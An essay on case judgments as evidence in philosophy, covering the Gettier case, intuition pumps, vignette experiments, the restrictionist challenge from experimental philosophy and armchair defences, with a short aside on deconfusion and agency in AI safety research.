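# Intuitions about cases as evidence for clarifying concepts: the challenge from experimental philosophy

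## What a judgment about a case is and what it is used for

The method of cases tests an account of a concept against judgments about particular situations, real or imagined. For example, a philosopher who holds that knowledge consists in meeting certain conditions describes a person who meets them and asks whether that person knows. If the answer is no, the judgment counts against the account. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, treat this method as a primary approach to conceptual analysis, the traditional attempt to say what a concept consists in.

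Experimental philosophers study such judgments with the tools of psychology and other sciences. *Experimental Philosophy* (Machery 2024) says that the field became a self-conscious research programme in the early 2000s, and divides it into a positive and a negative programme. The positive programme seeks to understand philosophically important concepts and the psychology behind their use. The negative programme aims to undermine some of philosophy's dominant methods, including thought experiments, on the ground that biases easily sway people's judgments about cases or that the judgments vary between groups. The dispute also matters outside philosophy, because people who work on AI safety test their definitions of words such as "agent" and "deception" against examples too.

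### The Gettier case

The best-known application of the method is Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Gettier argued against a definition on which a person S knows a proposition P if and only if P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P. Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer had recently defended close variants, in which Chisholm replaced justification with adequate evidence and Ayer replaced it with the right to be sure.

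Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that someone who is justified in believing P, sees that P entails Q, and accepts Q for that reason is justified in believing Q.

In his story, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. So Smith has strong evidence that Jones is the man who will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He deduces from this, and believes, that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket.

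The argument against the definition then runs as follows.

1. If the definition is correct, anyone who has a justified true belief that P knows that P.
2. Smith has a justified true belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. It is true because of his own coins, he believes it, and he deduced it from something for which he had strong evidence.
3. So, if the definition is correct, Smith knows it.
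4. Smith does not know it.
5. So the definition is not correct.

A counterexample is a situation that fits an account but not the concept, or fits the concept but not the account. One is enough to refute the definition, because "if and only if" covers every possible person and situation. For the same reason, the situation need not have happened. Each counterexample refutes only one half of the definition. Gettier showed that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge, but they may still be necessary.

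Steps 2 and 4 each depend on a judgment about Smith. Most discussion concerns the judgment in step 4, that Smith does not know. But a defender of the definition could also reject the judgment in step 2, that Smith is justified, by denying that a belief inferred from a false premise can be justified. Gettier supported step 4 by pointing out that the belief is true because of the number of coins in Smith's pocket, while Smith based it on a count of the coins in Jones's. Philosophers disagree over whether the argument depends on that reason or on the immediate impression that Smith does not know.

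### Case judgments, intuitions and intuition pumps

"Smith does not know" is a case judgment, a verdict on whether a concept applies in a described situation. Philosophers also rely on such verdicts outside the theory of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives several examples alongside Gettier's. In one, a surgeon could save five patients by secretly killing a sixth person who has come in for a check-up and giving them her organs. The judgment that this is wrong counts against the theory that an action is right exactly when it maximises well-being. In another, one can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun. The judgment that the shadow does not explain the height counts against the theory that to explain a fact is to deduce it from laws of nature and other truths.

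Many writers call these verdicts intuitions. Those who distinguish the two reserve "intuition" for a case judgment that strikes a person as true without conscious inference. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, roughly describes an intuition as a judgment whose origin the person cannot fully trace. The person can say only that it did not come wholly from reasoning, perception, memory or another source they are aware of.

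Philosophers disagree about what sort of mental state an intuition is. David Lewis held that intuitions are simply opinions. Peter van Inwagen suggested that some are tendencies that draw us towards a belief without making us accept it. George Bealer took them to be distinct conscious episodes in which something comes to seem true. In favour of Bealer's view, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one line still looks longer than another to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. Similarly, a person who has worked out which of the conflicting propositions in a paradox is false may still feel drawn to it. Timothy Williamson reports no such seeming in his own case beyond a conscious inclination to believe. The disagreement matters in practice because a participant who ticks a box on a questionnaire has given a case judgment, but the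 tick does not show which of these states was behind it.

Some thought experiments seem to produce the very judgment they ask for. Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in *The Milk of Human Intentionality* (1980), a reply to John Searle's Chinese room. Searle had imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, so well that people outside think he speaks the language. Searle judged that the man understands no Chinese, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Dennett objected that the story drew intuitions in Searle's favour by presenting the case misleadingly. The term has come to mean a thought experiment designed to draw out a particular intuition. "They're not arguments, they're stories," Dennett said in Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), where he also admitted that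 his first use of the term was derogatory. In a 2013 book he insisted that he loved intuition pumps and thought only a few of them downright deceptive.

Dennett took his test for a good intuition pump from Douglas Hofstadter, with whom he edited a collection on the mind. The test is to vary the details of the story, like turning knobs on a device, and see whether the intuition stays. The forum post *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* lists five knobs that the two men turned on the Chinese room: what the system is made of, how accurately it computes, how large it is, what kind of being sits inside and how fast that being works. Dennett held that the intuition shifts with them. He argued that once a reader considers the whole system and what it would have to do to hold a conversation in Chinese, it is no longer obvious that nothing there understands.

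The test needs a prior view of which details ought to matter. Changing the number of coins in the case from ten to eleven should make no difference. But if Smith had also counted his own coins and knew that either he or Jones would get the job, he could well know that the winner has ten coins, and it would be suspicious if the verdict stayed the same.

### The word, the concept and the thing

Suppose nearly everyone agrees that Smith does not know. Their agreement may be evidence about the English word "know", which speakers do not apply to someone who is right by luck. It may be evidence about the concept of knowledge, the mental structure people use to sort those who know from those who do not, which speakers of another language may share under a different word. Or it may be evidence about knowledge itself, regardless of what anyone thinks or says about it. Philosophers have used case judgments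 for all three purposes, often without saying which.

Sytsma and colleagues note that drawing a conclusion about a concept from people's use of a word takes an extra inference. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked participants whether a character whose every action was fixed in advance had acted "of her own free will", and drew conclusions about the ordinary concept of free will. But a participant might accept or reject such a phrase because of how it sounds in the sentence.

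Asking about a concept is different from asking about the thing it applies to. Balaguer (2015), in *Conceptual analysis and x-phi*, compares two ways of asking what a decision is. A neuroscientist wants to know what physical events decisions are, while a philosopher who asks about the concept wants to know what we mean when we call something a decision. Likewise, chemists discovered that water is H2O, but people had the concept of water long before and could apply it without knowing chemistry.

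Hilary Kornblith thinks philosophers should study things themselves rather than our concepts of them. *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007), a seminar handout, reports his comparison with chemists, who would be unwise to study their own concept of an acid, since it may contain errors and gaps. Alvin Goldman disagrees, and in *Philosophical theory and intuitional evidence* (2002) he treats an intuition as evidence about the content of the judge's own concept. In *Philosophical intuitions*, he adds that philosophers give imaginary examples the same weight as real ones, which would be odd if they were investigating a natural phenomenon. Kornblith can accept this description of what philosophers do and reply that they should do something else.

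Philosophers also have no settled view on how ordinary usage bears on what free will or knowledge is. Balaguer has asked many who work on such questions, and his impression is that most think either that the facts about ordinary usage are irrelevant or that they count alongside others, such as whether the ordinary concept is coherent. He himself argues that the linguistic intentions of ordinary people settle the matter.

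What an experimental result shows depends on what the judgments are taken to be evidence about. Imagine a town in which half the people say that Smith knows and half say that he does not. If the judgments are evidence about the word, the town uses it in two ways and nobody has made a mistake. If they are evidence about a concept, either the townspeople have two concepts or they share one that some of them misapply. If they are evidence about knowledge itself, half the town is wrong about Smith, and judging cases begins to look like a poor way to study knowledge. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported in 2001 that judgments about a Gettier case differed between cultural groups. Later researchers have contested this result, and philosophers who accept it can still draw any of these conclusions. Agreement can also be interpreted in different ways. It is excellent evidence of how people talk but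 much weaker evidence about the nature of the thing they are talking about, since whole communities have agreed on falsehoods.

### How a vignette study works

Philosophers have long checked their verdicts by asking other people. Christopher Hill suggested to some informants that an injured soldier might have a severe pain while denying it, and reported that they all found the idea absurd. Kevin Reuter and Justin Sytsma gave 57 people a short story about soldiers who show no sign of pain during a battle, deny feeling any, and report severe pain afterwards. When asked to choose between two descriptions, 70.2% chose the one in which the soldier has a pain but does not feel it. The story differed slightly from Hill's, and the forced choice may have influenced some answers, but the result is hard to reconcile with his report that everyone rejected the idea.

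In the simplest vignette study, people read a short story and answer a question about it. Giving one story to one group shows what proportion of the group gave each answer. To learn what produces the answers, the experimenter has to compare at least two versions of the study, or conditions.

Sytsma and colleagues describe such a comparison, which Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe ran in 2007. All 41 participants read about Universe A, in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and about a second universe in which they do not. One group, chosen at random, answered the general question of whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. The other group read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. When asked whether Bill is fully morally responsible,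 only 28% said no.

Random assignment allows a causal conclusion. Chance decides who reads which text, so religious, tired or philosophically trained people are equally likely to land in either group, and the groups differ systematically only in the text they read. Chance alone can still produce a gap in the answers, so experimenters calculate how often it would. With about twenty people in each group and no real effect, a gap of 58 percentage points would turn up less than once in a thousand tries. The difference in the texts therefore very probably caused the difference in the answers.

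It is less clear which difference between the texts changed the answers, because Bill's story is both more concrete than the general question and far more upsetting. Further studies can separate such features by changing one at a time, which amounts to applying Dennett's method of turning the knobs to other people's judgments. If the two groups understood the question the same way, their majority answers cannot both be right, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, then Bill is not. The comparison does not show which group was right.

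When researchers compare existing groups, such as people with different personalities or from different cultures, they cannot assign participants to the groups at random, so some other difference between the groups may account for the result. For example, Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely found that the more extroverted of 58 participants were more likely to judge that a person in a deterministic story acts freely.

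### Deconfusion, and whether a thermostat is an agent

Gettier started with a definition and found a counterexample to it, but research on AI safety often starts with confident verdicts on a few examples and no definition worth attacking. Nate Soares (2018) called the work of getting out of this position "deconfusion", by which he meant making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He used the term in *2018 Update*, a strategy statement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

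His example is infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give eight equals zero. Georg Cantor and later mathematicians developed exact notions that resolved the confusion. On Cantor's account of the size of a collection, adding eight things to an infinite collection leaves its size unchanged, and subtracting one infinite size from another has no single answer. Mathematicians thus gave up the intuitive judgment that adding eight things must make any collection larger. In this respect deconfusion resembles explication, Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. Soares does not dismiss intuition, though. He points out that Michael Faraday had a largely correct but unformalised grasp of electromagnetism long before James Clerk Maxwell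 put it into equations. Faraday, however, could check his ideas in a laboratory.

The notions that Soares thought were still confused included "optimization", "aiming" and the idea of a system that reasons about the real world. He judged that ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the real world and that Go programs do not. He then asked why a hunter-gatherer's muddled thoughts about a forest full of spirits should count as a little representation of reality when a chessboard does not. He had no account that explained his judgments about the two cases, and he suspected that the question itself was confused.

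Whether a thermostat is an agent is a question of the same form. A simple thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, so the heating runs for longer if someone opens a window. If an agent is defined as a thing that acts to bring about a particular state of its surroundings, a thermostat is an agent, and the judgment that it is not one would count against the definition. A definition that requires an agent to foresee the results of its actions excludes the thermostat, so the judgment that it is a very simple agent would count against this definition. Many people hesitate over the case, perhaps because they are unsure whether the English word "agent" covers thermostats, because their concept of an agent does not settle the question, or because agency itself comes in degrees, with no point at which it begins.

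## The argument that untested case judgments should not be relied on

A person who hesitates over the thermostat knows that the case is doubtful. Experimental philosophers have raised the more worrying possibility that someone can feel sure of a verdict but would have given the opposite one if they had read a different story first or grown up in a different place. The restrictionist challenge is the argument that such findings should restrict the use of untested case judgments as evidence. Sytsma and colleagues sort the findings into heterogeneity, where groups or individuals differ in their judgments, and instability, where judgments change with how the case is presented. They also count it as heterogeneity when a case splits the members of one group.

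### The core argument

Most versions of the challenge share what Nado, in *How To Think About Philosophical Methodology*, calls the experimentalists' Core Argument. Steps 1 to 4 below condense her version, and steps 5 and 6 extend it to untested cases.

1. Some case judgments vary with factors that have no bearing on whether the judgments are true.
2. A source of judgments that varies in this way is unreliable.
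3. An unreliable source cannot justify a philosophical belief.
4. So the case judgments that vary cannot justify philosophical beliefs.
5. Before testing a case, nobody can tell whether judgments about it vary.
6. So philosophers should not rely on judgments about cases that nobody has tested.

The argument is attractive because it can show that some case judgments are wrong without first establishing which ones are right. Experimenters have reported that these judgments vary with culture, social class, personality, emotional state and the order of the cases. Whether Smith knows who will get the job cannot depend on which story a reader saw a minute earlier. If the earlier story changes many readers' verdicts, some of those readers are wrong, and the experimenter can conclude this without knowing what knowledge is.

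It can be hard to show that a factor has no bearing on the truth, though. Bach, in *On the Limitations and Criticism of Experimental Philosophy*, points out that researchers can check a financial adviser's forecasts against the market but have no similar check for verdicts about knowledge or causation. It is therefore easier for them to show that a factor influences verdicts than that it distorts them. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood suggest that readers may learn from an earlier case, so that the order of presentation improves their later judgments. Kirk Ludwig suggests that people from some cultural backgrounds may be better placed than others to judge how names refer to things. Bach allows that even a font that is hard to read might make people think harder.

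The suggestion about learning explains less than it seems to. Suppose one earlier story makes readers more willing to say that Smith knows, and another makes them less willing. Smith either knows or he does not, so one of the stories has moved readers toward the wrong answer. Ludwig's suggestion is harder to refute, because one group may judge better than another. But a philosopher who relies on it needs a reason to think her group judges better, beyond the fact that she belongs to it.

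Step 2 depends on how much the judgments vary. Edouard Machery, the most radical of the restrictionists, proposes to look at the overall split of answers as well as the gap between groups. Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, illustrate why with two imaginary populations, each with two groups of equal size. In one population, 100% of one group and 70% of the other say yes to a question. The gap is large by the usual standards of psychology, but 85% of the whole population still agree. In the other population, 52% of one group and 48% of the other say yes. The gap is tiny, but half the people are wrong, whatever the right answer is. The share of people who give the most popular answer is therefore the highest share that can be right. A close split proves that the judges are unreliable on that case, but broad agreement does not prove that they are reliable, since 85%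 of people could be making the same mistake.

### From cultural difference to undetectable error

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich reported in 2001 that students with East Asian backgrounds were much more likely than others to say that the person in a Gettier story really knows. The result is contested, but the worry it raised does not depend on it, because the worry concerns whose judgments count. If verdicts follow upbringing, a philosopher who consults only her own verdict, or those of colleagues brought up as she was, may be learning more about her upbringing than about knowledge.

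In 2007 Joshua Alexander and Weinberg generalised the worry and introduced the name "restrictionist". They wrote, in a sentence Nado quotes, that the evidence seemed to point to "the unsuitability of intuitions to serve as evidence at all". Nado thinks such claims are too broad. Philosophers apply the word "intuition" to judgments about right and wrong, about logic and about knowledge, and she doubts that a single mental capacity produces all of them. If emotion plays a part in producing moral judgments but not logical ones, then finding that an upsetting story changes people's moral verdicts gives no reason to doubt their logical judgments. She recommends many narrow criticisms instead of a single general one. Critics who follow this advice can also answer the complaint that they must rely on intuitions about evidence to argue against intuitions, because they can trust their judgments about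 evidence while criticising judgments of another kind.

Weinberg's 2007 paper *How to challenge intuitions empirically without risking skepticism* offered a different remedy. It called a source of evidence "hopeful" if its users can detect and correct its errors. Eyesight is fallible but hopeful. Someone who thinks she sees water on a hot road can walk up to it, ask a companion, or remember that heat can make a dry road look wet. Weinberg argued that philosophers have no comparable checks on their verdicts about imagined cases. A philosopher who misjudges a case will probably never encounter anything that shows her the mistake, and her colleagues may share it.

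Other critics have made the same complaint in terms of calibration, which means checking an instrument against something known independently, as one checks a thermometer in melting ice. Irikefe's *The Calibration Critique of the Philosophical Method of Cases* names Robert Cummins and Avner Baz alongside Weinberg as critics who hold that nobody can calibrate case judgments. The complaint has force because the judgments are supposed to tell us what knowledge is, and philosophers would have less need of them if they had an independent way of finding that out.

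Weinberg's demand places the burden of proof on people who use intuitions as evidence. In Bach's summary of the restrictionists' position, people should stop using intuitions as evidence in contexts prone to error until they can show either that the distorting influences are absent or that they have corrected for them. The critic does not need to prove that any particular verdict is false.

### Machery's three arguments

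Machery's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) draws the much more severe conclusion that philosophers should all but give up the method of cases. He objects to using a verdict about a case to test a claim, as Gettier did when he used a verdict on Smith to refute a definition. He accepts cases that merely illustrate a theory or provoke puzzlement.

He also denies that such verdicts are special mental states called intuitions. In a summary of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, he likens them to the judgments we make about events in a newspaper article or a novel. He can therefore avoid the dispute about what intuitions are. But in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, Cappelen asks why verdicts about philosophical cases should be so unreliable if they are ordinary judgments and ordinary judgments are generally reliable.

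Machery answers that philosophical cases tend to have "disturbing characteristics", and he describes three. A case is unusual if ordinary life gives people no practice in judging anything like it. A case is atypical if it separates features that normally go together. For instance, a true and well-supported belief is not normally true by accident, but in a Gettier case it is. Entanglement occurs when details that only make the story vivid influence the verdict, for example if people judged Smith differently because the story mentioned coins instead of keys. The LSE Review of Books' review of the book (2017) explains that philosophers can hardly avoid such cases. Rival theories of knowledge usually agree about everyday situations, so philosophers have to look at strange ones to choose between them.

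With this explanation in place, Machery gives three arguments.

- **Unreliability.** Demographic differences and changes of presentation strongly influence judgments about most of the cases that experimenters have examined, so those judgments are unreliable. Most other philosophical cases resemble the examined ones. Philosophers should therefore suspend judgment about the situation in a philosophical case unless they know that it elicits a reliable judgment.
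- **Dogmatism.** Many people disagree with philosophers' verdicts. If these people are as well placed to judge as philosophers are, a philosopher who keeps to her own verdict is being dogmatic. She should suspend judgment about every case except those that she knows do not divide such equals.
- **Parochialism.** People who give different verdicts may not be disagreeing, because they may mean different things by "knowledge". But then a philosopher who studies only what her own group means needs some reason to think that it deserves more attention than what other people mean.

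In a review of *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Strohminger points out that the arguments from dogmatism and parochialism form a dilemma. In the imaginary town that is split over Smith, the argument from dogmatism applies if everyone means the same thing by "knows", because nobody has a special reason to think her half is right. The argument from parochialism applies if they mean two different things, because an account of knowledge based on one half's answers then describes only what that half calls knowledge. Only the argument from dogmatism assumes that lay people judge as well as philosophers do, which defenders of philosophical expertise reject. But a philosopher might escape the argument from parochialism by giving a good reason for studying one of the two notions, for example that it is more useful in science.

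### Claims about what must be so

Many philosophical theories are about what is necessarily so, meaning what holds in every possible situation. The definition of knowledge that Gettier attacked is a claim of this kind if it is meant to say what knowledge must be. Machery argues that many central philosophical questions are about necessities, and that we often cannot answer them because philosophers can establish necessities only by considering unusual and atypical cases, about which they should suspend judgment. He concludes that we will never know whether everything is physical, or whether causation is just a matter of what would have happened without the cause, and he recommends setting most such questions aside.

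He rejects several other ways of learning about these necessities. He does not believe in a special faculty of intuition, because psychology gives no reason to posit one. He thinks studying the meanings of words will not help either, since a word's meaning leaves open whether it applies in many strange situations. He also denies that philosophers can justify preferring the simpler of two theories by pointing out that scientists do so. In his view, scientists choose mainly by fit with the data, and when they do favour simplicity they have a specific reason, such as avoiding a statistical model that fits accidents in the data.

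Strohminger objects that he has overlooked a route to knowledge of necessity that Saul Kripke made famous. A person may know that something is true, know that it is necessary if true, and infer that it is necessary. Many philosophers hold, for example, that if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. Neither step need involve judging a strange imaginary case. The route does not help every theory, however. To use it to show that knowledge is necessarily justified true belief, someone must first know that all actual knowledge is justified true belief, and that if this is true, it is necessarily true.

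Strohminger also argues that Machery's reasoning may fall under his own ban. Machery relies on judgments that certain influences are large enough to make people unreliable, and that philosophers and lay people are equally well placed to judge. On his broad definition, these look like judgments about actual cases. If he narrows the definition so that only examples count, his premises escape the ban, but so does much influential philosophy in which examples play a small part. In *Challenges for an experimentalist's skepticism about cases*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri (2023) object that Machery's criticism is itself the kind of ambitious claim that he says nobody can establish. These objections count against a general ban, but they have less force against the narrow criticisms that Nado recommends, because someone can reject verdicts on stories about implanted devices while trusting judgments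 about sample sizes.

### From reliability to better methods

Weinberg and Alexander now think that the debate has focused on the wrong question. In their 2020 reply to Machery, they argue that experimental philosophers, with anything like their current methods, cannot establish the kind of unreliability that his argument needs. Measuring how often a method gives correct verdicts would require knowing which verdicts are correct and which cases to average over, and nobody has a list of all philosophical cases. Weinberg and Alexander conclude that the evidence supports reforming the method but not abandoning it.

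Weinberg and Alexander (2025), in *Standing Up for Philosophy*, develop this into a general position. They ask what experiments can add to the method of cases that philosophers cannot get from the armchair, and they reject the question of whether intuitions about cases are reliable enough to provide knowledge. They call their question one of methodological rationality, meaning how inquirers should choose and improve their methods, rather than whether a given belief amounts to knowledge.

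Medicine shows the difference. Doctors knew many things about their patients before anyone ran a double-blind trial, in which neither patient nor doctor knows who has received the real treatment. Those who proposed such trials only had to show that hopes and expectations influenced doctors' observations and that blinding removed the influence, not that the observations were worthless. Nado makes the same comparison and adds that people whose job is inquiry should meet higher standards than people in daily life, since they have the time and resources. She observes that philosophers have no standard procedure like blinding for keeping bias out of their judgments.

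This approach does not need step 3 of the core argument. A philosopher's verdict may give her a justified belief, or even knowledge, and it could still be a poor decision to base a theory on it when an easy experiment would have caught a likely error. This conclusion is weaker than Machery's but harder to reject, because someone who grants that eyesight and case judgments are about equally fallible can still accept it. Its practical consequences depend on how much experiments help. An experiment can show that a verdict changes with the order of the cases, but not which verdict is correct, whereas a double-blind trial does help to show whether a drug works.

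Another restatement, *What is the experimentalist challenge to the method of cases?* (Synthese, 2025), describes the method as using thought experiments to test hypotheses about more than what is actually so. A rational test of a hypothesis must have been shown to work, and the paper treats the instability of case judgments as an obstacle to showing this. It challenges users of the method to indicate how to remove the obstacle, and concludes that they have not yet done so. This version of the argument does not depend on an estimate of how often case judgments go wrong. A chemist whose indicator paper sometimes turned red or blue according to which sample she had tested before would want to know when this happened before she drew conclusions from the colour, even if she thought it rare.

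### From the cases studied to the cases not studied

Experimenters have tested only some of the cases that philosophers use, so every version of the challenge has to make some claim about the rest, and this is its weakest step. Machery claims that if most of the examined cases elicit unreliable judgments, then most philosophical cases plausibly do. According to Hawke and Schoonen, he gives three reasons: the examined cases share many properties with other philosophical cases, they are famous and philosophers use them as templates for new ones, and philosophical cases in general tend to have the disturbing characteristics.

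Hawke and Schoonen reply that Machery's sample of cases is not random. Suppose philosophers have invented 1,000 cases, and judgments about 100 of them are unstable. Experimenters test 40 cases that already looked suspicious and find unstable judgments about 30. Anyone who inferred that judgments about three quarters of all cases are unstable would overestimate the true share, one tenth, by a factor of 7.5.

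It is hard to establish whether experimenters chose their cases because they looked unstable. They do not seem to have done so with the Gettier case, since few thought experiments have produced as much agreement among philosophers. Other tested cases look more suspect from the start, such as Truetemp, in which an implanted device gives a man true beliefs about the temperature without his knowing why. Experimenters probably chose more cases for their fame than out of suspicion, but famous cases may not be a fair sample either. A case can become famous because nearly everyone accepts the verdict or because philosophers keep arguing about it, and the disputed cases are likely to be less stable than those in ordinary journal articles. Nado's point about the variety of intuitions adds to the difficulty, since a finding about moral cases may be little evidence about cases of knowledge.

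Restrictionists can reply that their challenge does not need a representative sample. According to Sytsma and colleagues, it arguably requires only that some case judgments vary in a troubling way and that nobody can reliably tell which ones before testing. Machery compares this to a brand of eggs. If some of the eggs carry Salmonella, we stop eating that brand, even if we do not know that every egg is contaminated.

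Hawke and Schoonen reply with another example about eggs. In 2017 an insecticide contaminated many eggs in the Netherlands, but the authorities advised caution and did not tell people to stop eating eggs, because a number on each shell showed which ones were suspect. Hawke and Schoonen think that Machery's own disturbing characteristics can show which case judgments are suspect in the same way. A story about an evil demon, for example, is plainly remote from ordinary life. They contrast this with a story about Paul, who telephones a hospital and hears that it has admitted a woman with his wife's name. The patient is someone else, but his wife happens to be in another hospital. So Paul is right that his wife is in hospital, but most people deny that he knows it. Hawke and Schoonen break the story into two parts that are each easy to judge. The call told Paul nothing about his wife, wherever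 she was, and she was in fact in a hospital. The combination is rare, but they see no reason why combining two easy judgments should make either unreliable. Cappelen likewise points out that an unusual thing can be easy to judge, as an orange elephant would be.

Hawke and Schoonen cite studies by Jennifer Wright suggesting that ordinary people notice when their own verdicts about knowledge are unstable. In *Finding the Bounds of Machery's Critique*, Akagi (2019) calls Machery's claim that we cannot know which cases are sound "somewhat overstated". He thinks it conceivable that philosophers could learn to construct less disturbing cases.

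But the hospital story also supports the restrictionists. Machery and colleagues compared it with another textbook Gettier case, in which a person looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. They found that 85% of participants judged that Paul only thinks he knows, while 63% said the same of the person looking at the clock. Hawke and Schoonen explain that the two stories differ in structure. The hospital is a trustworthy source that misled Paul by bad luck, whereas the stopped clock is a useless source that happened to be right. This explanation may well be correct, and if so, the difference in answers is no sign of unreliability. But it came after the data, and a philosopher could not have predicted a gap of 22 percentage points from the armchair by looking at the surface of the two stories. Entanglement is even harder to spot, as Hawke and Schoonen admit, because people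 influenced by an irrelevant detail usually do not notice.

How much caution untested cases call for therefore depends on how common unstable ones are. Joshua Knobe has questioned whether the relevant variation is widespread, and Stich and Machery replied in 2023 that he understates what the literature reports. The frequency makes a large difference to a theory that rests on several verdicts. If one untested case in ten is unstable, and the cases are independent of one another, a philosopher who relies on five has a 59% chance that all five are stable. If half are unstable, the chance is about 3%.

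## Two defences of judging cases from the armchair

The chance that all five of a philosopher's cases are stable matters only if her theory rests on five verdicts given without argument. Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen hold that philosophers instead argue for what they say about a case, so surveys of other people's reactions do not bear on whether the philosophers are right. Timothy Williamson and Jennifer Nagel defend the verdicts themselves. They hold that people judge cases without argument all day long and mostly get them right. Horvath calls the first camp "intuition detractors" and the second "intuition apologists".

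### Whether Gettier argued for his verdict

Deutsch set out his position in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015). Lynch, in his *Review of The Myth of the Intuitive*, explains that it starts from an ambiguity. "The intuition that Smith does not know" can mean someone's state of mind or what that person thinks, namely that Smith does not know. Deutsch agrees that philosophers use what the person thinks as evidence, because if Smith does not know, the definition is false, but he denies that they use the state of mind. Similarly, a detective who reasons from the fact that a window was open is not reasoning from the fact that she believes it was open.

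But how could Gettier tell that Smith does not know? Deutsch answers that Gettier gave an argument, which Lynch lays out roughly as follows.

1. Smith has a justified true belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and this belief is true by luck.
2. If someone knows something, their belief in it is not true by luck.
3. So Smith does not know that the successful applicant has ten coins in his pocket.

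Gettier describes the luck but never states step 2, though Deutsch thinks he comes close to proposing it. Horvath finds similar reasoning in Gettier's other case. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but "by the sheerest coincidence" Brown is in Barcelona. Gettier concludes that Smith does not know what he inferred, and Horvath takes the coincidence to be Gettier's main reason. Deutsch also points out that Gettier's paper never uses the word "intuition" or any synonym for it.

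On the rival reading, the coincidence is just part of the story, and Gettier expected his readers to see at once that Smith does not know. The principle about luck then explains a verdict they have already accepted. Lynch leans towards this reading because he thinks we should be surer of a verdict about one man than of a principle about all possible knowledge. He adds that people may come to understand and accept the principle only by thinking about cases like Gettier's. Deutsch replies that denying the verdict was always a serious option, since the definition had seemed so plausible, and that philosophers never say they are reasoning from a verdict to its best explanation.

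Lynch is right that the principle is the shakier of the two. Someone who happens to look out of the window as a fox crosses the garden is lucky to have a true belief about the fox, yet she knows it was there. To save the principle, a philosopher has to distinguish luck in getting one's evidence from luck in being right given that evidence, and the natural way to find this distinction is to compare the fox case with the coins case. The later history of the Gettier case also supports Lynch. Philosophers have explained Smith's ignorance by luck, by his reasoning from a falsehood, and by the lack of a suitable link between the fact and his belief. They have found counterexamples to many of these explanations, but most of them have kept the verdict. If the verdict had depended on one of the explanations, they would have had to reconsider it when that explanation failed.

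Deutsch can still argue that the principle is supported by another verdict, that a man who guesses a coin toss correctly did not know how the coin would land. The principle then supports the verdict on Smith. This argument also begins with a verdict on a case, but one that hardly anybody disputes.

Saul Kripke argued in a similar way in *Naming and Necessity*, Deutsch's other main example. Kripke was attacking the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. He imagined that a man called Schmidt had proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and that Kurt Gödel had got hold of the manuscript and taken the credit. According to the theory, people who know of Gödel only as the man who proved the theorem would then be talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke judged that they would not be, and he supported this with a real example. Many people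 know of Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind in fact discovered first. These people are mistaken about Peano, but they are not talking about Dedekind. The example is good support for Kripke's view because it has the same structure as the story about Gödel and is much easier to judge.

### Whether the challenge needs intuitions

Critics of Deutsch and Cappelen ask what such arguments ultimately rest on. Jennifer Nado doubts that philosophers have any obvious source other than intuition for many of their beliefs. Sytsma and colleagues describe the same doubt about Gettier, that a coincidence seems to count against knowledge only to someone who already finds it intuitive that it does. Horvath thinks this reply concedes the main point. If philosophers base their verdicts on general principles, then experimenters should have been testing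 the principles, but almost all of them have tested verdicts on particular cases. This is a fair complaint about the experiments, but it helps philosophers little, since nobody has shown that judgments about principles are any steadier. A philosopher who checks a principle against cases, as with the fox, also still relies on verdicts about those cases.

David Chalmers argues that a philosopher who gives arguments for a verdict may also be relying on its intuitive appeal, because having both kinds of support strengthens her position. Mortensen and Nagel (2014) endorse this point in *Armchair-friendly Experimental Philosophy*. Similarly, a witness who saw the thief may also mention the fingerprints as evidence.

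David Colaço and Edouard Machery doubt that philosophers generally argue for their verdicts. Cappelen and Deutsch have studied some famous texts closely, but nobody has reviewed the literature systematically. Horvath admits that some philosophers, such as Laurence BonJour and Frances Kamm, openly rely on intuitions, and he suspects that the practice is mixed, in unknown proportions. Fewer than 30% of the philosophers whom Kuntz and Kuntz surveyed in 2011 agreed that intuitions are essential to justification in philosophical methods, but this does not settle the question, because philosophers can be wrong about how they work.

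Colaço and Machery titled their 2017 reply *The Intuitive Is a Red Herring*. Machery holds that the challenge applies to judgments about cases, whether or not they are intuitions. Experimenters mostly ask participants whether Smith knows, not whether they find anything intuitive, so irrelevant influences on the answers are a problem for anyone who relies on such answers, even if they don't call them intuitions.

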